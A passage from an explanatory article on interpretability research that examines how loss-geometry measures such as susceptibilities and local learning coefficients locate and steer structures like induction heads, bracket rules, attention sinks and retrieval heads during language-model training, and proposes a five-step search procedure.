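The equation also predicts only the heads' average excess losses, not how well they copy. Wang and Murfet expected that giving induction patterns more weight would strengthen copying, because these patterns and the circuit appear on the same component. The susceptibilities describe small changes around a fully trained model, but the experiment trains new models from random weights. The mathematics therefore does not guarantee that the experiment will succeed.

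### Reweighting induction patterns

Wang and Murfet used the small two-layer model whose susceptibilities Baker and colleagues had studied. They measured susceptibilities for enough tokens to fill about 4,000 training steps, then trained new models for up to about 20,000 steps by repeating that text several times.

Tokens in induction patterns tend to have negative values on the second component. Tokens with values below −2 received a new weight in the loss, which was 0, 1, 2 or 4 depending on the model. Tokens with values above 0 kept a weight of 1, and the weight changed linearly between −2 and 0. When the new weight was 4, a token with a value of −1 had a weight of 2.5. Tokens with a weight of 0 stayed in the text, but the model's predictions of them did not affect the loss.

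This simplifies the rule, which in full would also lower the weight of word endings when it raises the weight of induction patterns. Wang and Murfet trained four models for each weight.

| Weight of strongly negative tokens | Induction heads | Second component's share of variance (one model each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed sooner, with higher prefix-matching scores | 2.88% |
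| 4 | Formed sooner, with higher scores, and often numbered three | 2.16% |

Lowering and raising the weight each changed the circuit in the predicted direction. Previous-token scores followed a similar pattern. But the component's share of the variance didn't rise with the number of heads, and it was lower at weight 4 than at weight 1. A small share can therefore indicate that the circuit is missing, but a larger share doesn't mean the circuit is stronger.

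The intervention also had side effects. At weight 0, the heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns almost vanished, but their susceptibilities to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat. Extra weight produced more and stronger induction heads but did not lower the loss on the original text. When Wang and Murfet compared one model per weight on that text, the model trained with ordinary weights had the lowest loss and the one trained with weight 0 had the highest.

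### Would selecting repeats work as well?

Any reasonable theory predicts the result at weight 0, because training does little to reward an induction head when repeated pairs don't count towards the loss. The HAPAX training in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* also ignored repeated pairs, and it produced fewer and weaker induction heads without using any geometry.

Finding repeated pairs takes a simple search through the text. Measuring the susceptibilities for Wang and Murfet's experiment took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the compute used to train the model.

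The faster growth at weights 2 and 4 was a little harder to predict, because rewarding a pattern doesn't always produce a head for it. Sabry and Belz added copying exercises to ordinary text. When the exercises repeated random tokens in reverse (A B C D E, then E D C B A), scores for copying backwards stayed near zero in models of every size.

For forward copying, though, plain repeats were clearly enough to raise the scores. Chen and colleagues had also made induction heads form sooner by repeating influential training samples. But Sabry and Belz's exercises raised induction scores without making the strongest heads more important, so the extra heads at weight 4 need a further check. Removing the third head from Wang and Murfet's models would show whether the models needed it, which prefix-matching scores can't show.

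The geometric method could still be better at choosing which repeats to use. Its values are graded, so it might rank repeats that train the circuit above those the model can predict in other ways. It also doesn't need a definition of repetition, although it needs a trained model that already contains the circuit.

Researchers could test this by using a simple search for uncommon repeated pairs to choose the same number of tokens, then giving them the same weights. If the geometric choice changed the circuit more, or had fewer side effects, that would partly justify the extra work it takes. Wang and Murfet compared their reweighted models only with models trained on ordinary weights, which can't show whether the geometric choice is better than the simple search.

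An even better test would use the tokens on which the two methods disagree. Some tokens may have strongly negative values without completing a repeated pair, and others may complete one but have values near zero. Researchers could reweight each group separately. If the first group affected the circuit, the component would contain information that a search for repeats misses. If only the second did, the component would be a compute-intensive and incomplete way to find repeats. As a control, researchers could reweight along the third component by a similar amount, which should leave the circuit largely unchanged if the second component is specific to the circuit.

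### Choosing between two bracket rules

In Wang and Murfet's experiment with brackets, a model can fit the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The two rules disagree only on sequences such as ))((, which the training data left out, so selecting examples of the wanted behaviour isn't possible.

The researchers used the missing sequences to test which rule a model had learned. A model that checks nesting rejects them and scores near 1, while a model that compares counts accepts them and scores near 0.

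Since Bayesian updating favours the lower local learning coefficient (LLC) when losses are equal, Wang and Murfet tried to favour nesting by lowering its LLC and raising that of counting. The matrix χ now has two rows, one for each solution, and a column for each training sequence. If *a* and *c* are the sums of squares in the nesting and counting rows, and *b* is the sum of the products of their entries, the inversion rule gives:

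$$dh \propto (a+b)\,\chi^{\text{count}} - (b+c)\,\chi^{\text{nest}}$$

When *a* equals *c*, each sequence's weight should change in proportion to the gap χ<sup>count</sup> − χ<sup>nest</sup>. Wang and Murfet used this gap as an approximation. They measured 1,024 sequences in 30 trained models, then compared the three models that scored highest on the deciding sequences with the three that scored lowest. Two kinds of incorrect sequence stood out:

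- "Almost nested" sequences, such as (()))), are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. The measurements predicted that adding them would raise the LLC of nesting relative to counting.
- "Almost equal" sequences, such as ))(), have counts that differ by two. Reading from the left, closing brackets are ahead at least as often as opening ones. The measurements predicted that adding these would raise the LLC of counting relative to nesting.

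The researchers generated about 18,000 to 19,000 new sequences of each kind and put several copies of each into the training data in place of other incorrect sequences. They then trained 100 new models on each dataset.

| Training data | LLC of nesting | LLC of counting | Mean accuracy on the deciding sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Rose substantially | Hardly changed | 0.004 |
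| More "almost equal" sequences | Fell substantially | Fell slightly | 0.497 |

The first change worked as predicted. The second also moved accuracy in the intended direction, but contrary to the prediction, it did not raise the LLC of counting.

Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear rule. The added sequences were also based only loosely on the measurements. Some of the sequences that most strongly favoured nesting were correctly nested but had no obvious pattern, and the researchers left these out.

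There may be a simpler explanation. In both kinds of added sequence, the counts differ by two, so a model that compares counts should find them about equally hard. But the nesting error comes at the end of an "almost nested" sequence and usually much earlier in an "almost equal" one. Adding "almost nested" sequences could make the nesting rule harder to implement accurately, and adding "almost equal" ones could make it easier, with little effect on counting. This roughly matches the observed changes in the LLCs.

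The experiment is still better evidence for the method than the induction experiment is. The measurements identified useful training sequences even though both rules give the same answer on all of them. It is unclear whether the LLC was needed to find them. Researchers could instead select sequences on which nesting models have a higher loss than counting models, or the reverse, which would take much less compute. If that shifted the learned rule just as much, the experiment's success would provide little evidence about the geometry.

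### A comparison with a simpler rule

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) compared the method with a simpler rule on a different problem. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Developers use the scores from such models to train chatbots. Reward models often favour long, heavily formatted answers, even when those answers are wrong.

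The researchers used the inversion rule to weight each of 74,508 training pairs individually. They aimed to improve predictions on hard cases, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, while accepting worse predictions on easy cases, where the better answer has the more elaborate style. Over five runs, average accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard cases and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy cases.

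The weights correlated with the difference in length between the two answers, so the improvement might have come from length alone. To check, Wang and colleagues trained another model with weights based only on that difference. The table compares single runs.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary weights | Weights from susceptibilities | Weights from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 87.6 | 74.0 | 46.3 |
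| Hard cases | 42.0 | 54.3 | 72.0 |
| Separate benchmark | 74.0 | 72.5 | 64.6 |

The length rule overcorrected so much that the model did better on hard cases than on easy ones, and its accuracy on the separate benchmark fell by 9.4 points instead of 1.5. The susceptibilities therefore seem to contain useful information besides length. But the researchers tried the length rule at only one strength and acknowledge that another might give a better balance.

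The changes were also far too large for the linear theory to predict their size. The researchers conclude that the theory gives only the direction of the change, and that its usefulness at this strength is an experimental finding. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. The target was also a set of benchmark losses rather than a circuit inside the model, so the induction experiment still needs its own comparison with plain repeats.

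## Can training dynamics reveal other structures?

Five features made induction heads easier to find. Their rule is simple to state (A B … A → B), and a test on random tokens can score every head with little compute. In small models, a few heads perform most of the induction. These heads form in a short window of training, and their formation leaves a bump in the loss curve. Other structures may lack some or all of these features, so we can't infer from the success with induction how well the same methods would work elsewhere.

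### A structure nobody was looking for

One candidate comes from the small two-layer model in which induction patterns separated from other tokens during training. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues also followed a change in spacing tokens, such as spaces, tabs and newlines. It was the next most obvious change in their UMAP pictures of the model's susceptibilities.

At first, spacing tokens were spread along the whole cloud. Their average susceptibilities began to fall at around step 1,000, and by step 9,000 some of them had formed a separate group, before induction patterns separated from the rest. The group stayed separate when the researchers raised UMAP's number of neighbours from 45 to 125. By the end of training, the group had rejoined the main cloud as a protrusion, which they call the spacing fin.

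Most tokens in the fin are spaces that follow other spaces. Tokens further out tend to have more spacing tokens before them, up to 665. Average susceptibilities in the original 16 dimensions also change with the number of preceding spaces, so the ordering isn't just an effect of UMAP. Three other training runs produced similar overall maps.

Counting spaces would be useful in code, where a line's indentation often matches the line above. But the ordering doesn't prove that the model counts, because another space usually becomes easier to predict as a run gets longer, and the fin might order tokens by predictability instead. Researchers could test this by comparing spaces that have the same number of spaces before them but differ in predictability, such as the fifth space on a line in files that indent by four and in files that indent by eight.

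Wang and colleagues don't yet know the full mechanism, but they suspect the structure involves many heads. Its prominence probably depends on the tokeniser, which often makes a space a separate token instead of joining it to a word.

Expectations also had some influence on the discovery, because spacing was one of the eight categories the researchers had chosen in advance to colour the map.

### Clusters without preset categories

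Gordon and colleagues searched more systematically in the trained Pythia 14M. They measured susceptibilities for 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of The Pile, or 780,000 in all. After removing the response that all heads share, they linked each token to its nearest neighbours and looked for groups with few links to the outside. They measure this with a quantity called conductance:

$$\text{conductance}(S) = \frac{\text{links from } S \text{ to tokens outside it}}{\text{total links of the tokens in } S}$$

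If the tokens in a group have 1,000 links in total and 200 of them lead outside the group, the conductance is 0.2. For a random group it is close to 1, because hardly any of a token's neighbours belong to the same group.

The search starts from one token and ranks the others by how often a random walk from that token visits them. It cuts the ranking where the conductance is lowest and takes the tokens above the cut as a group, which it rejects if the conductance is still too high. Either way, it removes those tokens and starts again from another one. The first rounds mostly remove parts of the dense main cloud, which makes the smaller groups around it easier to find.

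This produced 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token. For example, an asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics. Others group different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. A language model wrote descriptions of the clusters, and the researchers reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their tokens.

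Gordon and colleagues checked the clusters against features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features of which only a few are active at once. They counted a cluster as matched if some feature was unusually active on its tokens but not on tokens from other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. The features came from the larger Pythia 70M, which may have affected the match rate. They also warn against reading too much into the rate, because a token can have several active features but belongs to only one cluster.

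The clusters also held together in larger models. When the researchers recalculated the links using susceptibilities from Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the conductance of the original clusters stayed well below 1. A new search in the larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because susceptibilities are harder to estimate in those models.

Both checks suggest that the clusters reflect real patterns in text that several models respond to, but they don't show how any model computes its response. For example, successive parts of an HTML tag, from the opening angle bracket to the closing one, have their own clusters. Gordon and colleagues describe these clusters as a linked network because tokens from one tend to appear in the contexts of another. Such links don't show that one attention head passes information to another, as happens through K-composition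 in induction.

The clusters come only from the end of training, so they don't show when each one formed. Researchers could estimate this from Pythia's earlier checkpoints. For now, the clusters are a long list of candidates. Each suggests a rule and supplies texts for testing it, but doesn't identify the heads involved.

### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. They are nearly as easy to score as induction heads. Xu counted them in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at the same checkpoints as the induction heads. A head counts as a sink if its attention to the first token is at least 30 times its average attention elsewhere and this is its most selective pattern. The table shows the percentage of all heads that were sinks in the two OLMo models.

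| Training tokens (billions) | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| 20–23 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| 104–117 | 7.4 | 42.2 |
| 264 | 70.3 | – |
| 419 | – | 50.8 |
| 1,350–1,677 | 80.9 | 71.5 |
| 3,048–3,355 | 80.9 | 74.2 |

Xu dates induction to the first checkpoint with at least three strong induction heads, and attention sinks to the first checkpoint where half of all heads are sinks. In OLMo 1B, induction appears after 23 billion training tokens and attention sinks after 264 billion, 11.5 times as many. In OLMoE, they appear after 20 billion and 419 billion tokens, a 21-fold difference. Xu concludes that induction and attention sinks develop in separate transitions.

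The size of the gap depends on comparing when three induction heads have formed with when half of all heads have become sinks. At its first published checkpoint, OLMoE already had about nine sinks among its 256 heads, so we can't tell whether sinks or induction heads appeared first. The order is clearer in OLMo 1B, which had no sinks at 52 billion tokens. In both models, sinks spread to most heads much later.

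Sinks spread abruptly in OLMo 1B and gradually in OLMoE. OLMo's share of heads with sinks rose by 63 percentage points between two neighbouring checkpoints, while training slightly more than doubled. That is about 54 points per doubling, compared with about 16 in OLMoE between 20 and 104 billion tokens. But OLMo's two checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, so the change could have been fairly smooth. Sinks also spread gradually in Pythia 1B, from 11% of heads at about 6 billion tokens to 58% at 300 billion. They seem to have started at about the same time as induction, but the checkpoints are too far apart to confirm this.

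Xu found no sinks in the first two layers of any model at any checkpoint. Unlike induction heads, sinks kept their role once they had it. Both patterns would make sinks easier to identify, but there are too many of them to form a small circuit. They are also hard to test by ablation, because they probably let a head do nothing when it has nothing useful to copy. Removing a head that is doing nothing should have little effect, whether or not the model needs a way to switch it off.

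### Retrieval heads

In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) studied retrieval heads, which find a fact in a long text when the model needs it to answer a question. Each test hides a sentence, such as "The secret passphrase is" followed by five random characters, in a long passage from a book, then asks for the passphrase. Bayram counted a head as a retrieval head if its strongest attention, just before the answer, fell on the hidden sentence in more than a tenth of the tests.

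An induction head attends by matching tokens, whereas this test classifies a head by whether it attends to the answer. A head can meet both definitions, since the words "secret passphrase" appear in both the hidden sentence and the question.

Bayram applied the test to 45 checkpoints from one training run of OLMo-2 7B, taken between 84 billion and 3,859 billion tokens. The model had about 100 retrieval heads until about 2,014 billion tokens. The number then rose roughly 3.5-fold and stayed between 300 and 449, apart from a brief drop to 112.

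In the finished model, removing the 87 heads found by the test reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while removing 87 random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 58 retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 58%, and removing random heads again had no effect. These ablation results are much clearer than those for induction in Pythia 1B and OLMoE.

But they don't explain the late rise. The finished OLMo-2 has 81 to 95 retrieval heads in Bayram's other measurements, far fewer than the late checkpoints. The last stage of training may have removed many of them, or the measurements may have used different text lengths, which affect the count. The threshold could also exaggerate the change. If several hundred heads rose from a score of 0.08 to 0.12, the count would jump even though no head had changed much. Plotting every head's score, and the model's accuracy at the same checkpoints,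 would show whether a new ability formed.

The average size of the heads' query weights fell as the number of retrieval heads rose, with a correlation of −0.75. Two quantities that both drift during one training run can easily correlate without being connected, so this doesn't show that retrieval heads can be detected from the weights alone. Bayram makes no claim about which change came first.

### Attention that follows grammar

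An older experiment went as far as changing the structure during training. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. (This is a different group from the one that traced induction heads to individual training texts.) Earlier researchers had found that some of BERT's heads attend from a word to a grammatically linked one, such as from a noun to its adjective. Chen and colleagues measured how often the best head for each type of link picked the right word.

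To date sudden changes, they looked for the point where a curve bends upward most sharply:

$$\text{break} = \arg\max_t \big\{[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]\big\}$$

Suppose a score is 10, 11, 12, 30 and 45 at evenly spaced checkpoints. At the third checkpoint, the previous increase was 1 and the next is 18, a difference of 17. The difference is 0 at the second checkpoint and −3 at the fourth, so the break is at the third.

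In all three training runs, attention to linked words rose first, along with a steep fall in the loss. Accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones improved soon afterwards. To test whether the attention pattern mattered, the researchers added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{linked pairs } (i,j)} \gamma(i,j)$$

Here γ(*i*, *j*) is the largest attention weight between words *i* and *j*. A positive λ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives *L*<sub>BERT</sub> and grammatical accuracy after 100,000 steps.

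| Training | Loss | Accuracy on grammar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74 |
| Attention to linked words rewarded | 2.39 | 74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention pattern is necessary for complex grammar, but the table supports a weaker claim. The model that never developed the pattern still kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over the 50% expected from guessing. The penalty also makes it harder for the model to use some of the most informative words in a sentence, which could harm its predictions even if grammar itself played no role.

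The penalised models also developed a competing strategy. Their loss dropped at around step 6,000, before the grammatical pattern would normally appear. After this drop, the models couldn't develop the usual sharp rise in grammatical attention, even when the researchers removed the penalty. Removing the penalty during the drop produced the worst models. The brief 3,000-step penalty slightly improved the loss, but this advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

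Grammatical attention shares most of induction's advantages. It has a clear rule, a score based on human annotations and a visible effect on the loss, and it forms at a well-defined point in training. But researchers already knew of it from finished models, so they didn't discover it by tracking training.

### Progress before the jump

A circuit can also grow for a long time without any visible change in performance. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30% of all possible pairs. The model soon memorised these, but it got most other pairs wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

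The finished model represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. Its logit for a possible answer *c* is roughly a weighted sum of five waves:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

For 100 + 50, the right answer is 150 − 113 = 37. When *c* is 37, *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, so every cosine is 1. For any other answer, the cosines partly cancel.

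Nanda and colleagues then went back to earlier checkpoints. They calculated the loss with only these five waves in the output (the restricted loss), and the loss on the training data with the five waves removed (the excluded loss). They found three phases:

| Passes through the data | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | The model memorised the training pairs |
| 1,400–9,400 | The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat |
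| 9,400–14,000 | The model discarded what it had memorised, and the test loss fell suddenly |

During the second phase, the model came to rely on the five waves for the training pairs too, although its answers hardly changed. The circuit was largely in place before the jump. Its growth depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the delayed jump didn't happen.

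Anyone watching the second phase would have needed to know which five waves to measure, and Nanda and colleagues learned that from the finished model. They also say that their measures can't predict when the jump will happen. Barez and colleagues say that researchers usually work out a mechanism at the end of training, then use it to measure progress at earlier checkpoints. The prefix-matching score has the same limitation.

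Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found some warning signs that can be detected without knowing the final circuit. They studied mostly shallow transformers that learn algorithmic tasks abruptly. During the plateau, the models' outputs tended to be repetitive, and their internal vectors for different tokens became nearly parallel. The models had often also learned an interpretable part of the solution. Repetition and parallel vectors are easy to measure in any model, but they only suggest that it is on a plateau, not what it will learn next.

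### Can loss geometry locate a circuit?

In the small two-layer model, the local learning coefficients of individual heads distinguished the induction heads from other heads. Ji and colleagues attempted a much harder test in Pythia 1B, where they identified a circuit without using geometry and then tested whether the geometry of the loss changed along with it.

The task was to close nested brackets of four types. After "( [ ]", for example, the correct closing bracket is ")". At the end of training, Pythia 1B's top prediction was correct at 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket came next. Most of its mistakes were opening brackets, which are usually valid there too. The model learned the skill gradually, so there was no sharp change to look for.

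Ji and colleagues used ablations and other interventions to assign roles to 26 of the model's 144 components (128 heads and 16 MLPs). In five stages, the circuit encodes the brackets, keeps a record of the open ones, reads the type that needs closing, converts this to a closing bracket and adjusts the final prediction. Removing the record of open brackets from the components that write it reduced accuracy on new sequences from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random information of the same dimension left accuracy at about 60%.

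They then measured each component at all 154 checkpoints. One measure was its causal effect, meaning how much the model's predictions changed when they removed its output. Another was its curvature, which is how quickly the predictions change as the component's weights move in random directions. If *F* is the matrix of curvatures (the Fisher matrix), a small random change of size *r* shifts the predictions on average by:

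$$\text{average change} \approx r^2 A, \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,F$$

With two weights whose curvatures are 3 and 1, *A* is 2, and a change of size 0.1 shifts the predictions by about 0.02.

For each component, the researchers correlated changes in *A* between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the component's causal effect, controlling for the model's overall loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median rank correlation was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation. Taken alone, these correlations suggest that curvature is a good guide to when a component's role develops.

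But when Ji and colleagues compared each component's curvature with the *median* causal effect across all components, the correlation was almost the same, at 0.50. Curvature therefore mostly follows a trend shared by the whole model. It can suggest that something is changing, but not which component is responsible. The correlation was also nearly as high for components outside the circuit (0.49) as for those in it (0.56), so searching for the strongest correlations wouldn't have picked out the bracket circuit.

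The comparison with the median isn't entirely fair, because averaging over many components removes noise that makes individual curves harder to match. When the researchers paired each component's curvature with the causal effect of a different, randomly chosen component, the correlation fell to 0.26. So curvature contains some information about individual components, but the shared trend obscures it.

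Two other measures were more specific. One counts the directions in which a component's weights are tightly constrained, which is closer to the idea behind the local learning coefficient. The other is how much the predictions change when the component's output is scaled slightly up or down.

| Measure | Correlation with the component's own effect | Correlation with the median effect | Correlation with own effect, circuit components only |
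|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Number of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 | – |

The number of constrained directions is specific to each component, but it hardly follows the circuit's growth. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows by making stronger use of directions that are already constrained, which doesn't raise the count. Sensitivity to scaling works very well, but it is close to a small ablation. It directly measures the component's effect on the bracket task, so researchers still have to choose a task first.

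Redundancy could also cause a search that measures one component at a time to miss an important group. Removing the eight first-layer heads together does far more harm than the sum of removing them one at a time. The sum of their curvatures correlated with the sum of their individual effects (0.71) but not with their joint effect (0.03).

The agreement also depends on the text. At the end of training, estimates of the local learning coefficient ranked the components in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the researchers hadn't identified the circuit.

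These results come from one model and one artificial task, but they suggest that researchers should remove the shared trend before looking for structures. The susceptibility results support this, since the first principal component captured the response common to all heads and the induction circuit became visible only in the second.

### A procedure for finding structures

Taken together, these cases support a search in five steps:

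1. **Detect a change.** Measure the model at closely spaced checkpoints, remove what all components have in common, and check that the change appears with another random seed.
2. **Propose a function.** Use the tokens and components that changed most to suggest a rule, and compare it with simpler explanations such as predictability.
3. **Score it.** Write a test on new text that the rule could fail, as random repeated tokens do for induction.
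4. **Ablate.** Remove the components with high scores, both singly and in groups, and compare the effect with removing random components from the same layers.
5. **Intervene on training.** Encourage or suppress the structure while the model learns, and check whether a simpler change to the data or the loss would do the same.

The cases start at different points and most stop early.

| Structure | Starting point | Last step reached |
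|---|---|---|
| Spacing structure | A change seen during training | Proposed function |
| Susceptibility clusters | Groups in a finished model | Proposed functions |
| Attention sinks | A known attention pattern | Score at each checkpoint |
| Retrieval heads | A known function | Ablation in finished models |
| Grammatical attention | A known attention pattern | Intervention on training |
| Addition by rotation | A circuit in a finished model | Intervention on training, through weight decay |
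| Bracket circuit | A chosen task | Ablation, with geometry compared afterwards |

Only the investigation of the spacing structure started from an unexplained change during training, and it has not passed the second step. The two investigations that reached the last step had a known target. A natural next experiment is to write a test for counting spaces, score the small model's 16 heads on it, and remove the highest-scoring ones singly and together. If the structure involves most of the heads, ablation may not separate it from the rest of the model, and changing the amount of indented code in the training data could be more informative.

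Even the full procedure would miss some structures. It starts from a noticeable change during training, so it may miss a skill that improves slowly, as bracket matching did in Pythia 1B. When a function is spread across many components, each one's effect can be too small to notice. Removing the shared trend could also remove the evidence of a structure that involves the whole model.

Rare abilities are also easy to miss. Suppose a structure lowers the loss by 5 nats on one token in 100,000. The average loss falls by only 0.00005 nats, too little to see on a training curve. Measuring individual tokens avoids this averaging, but a random sample the size of Gordon and colleagues' would contain only about eight such tokens. To find the structure, researchers would have to deliberately sample text where it helps, which requires some idea of what they are looking for.
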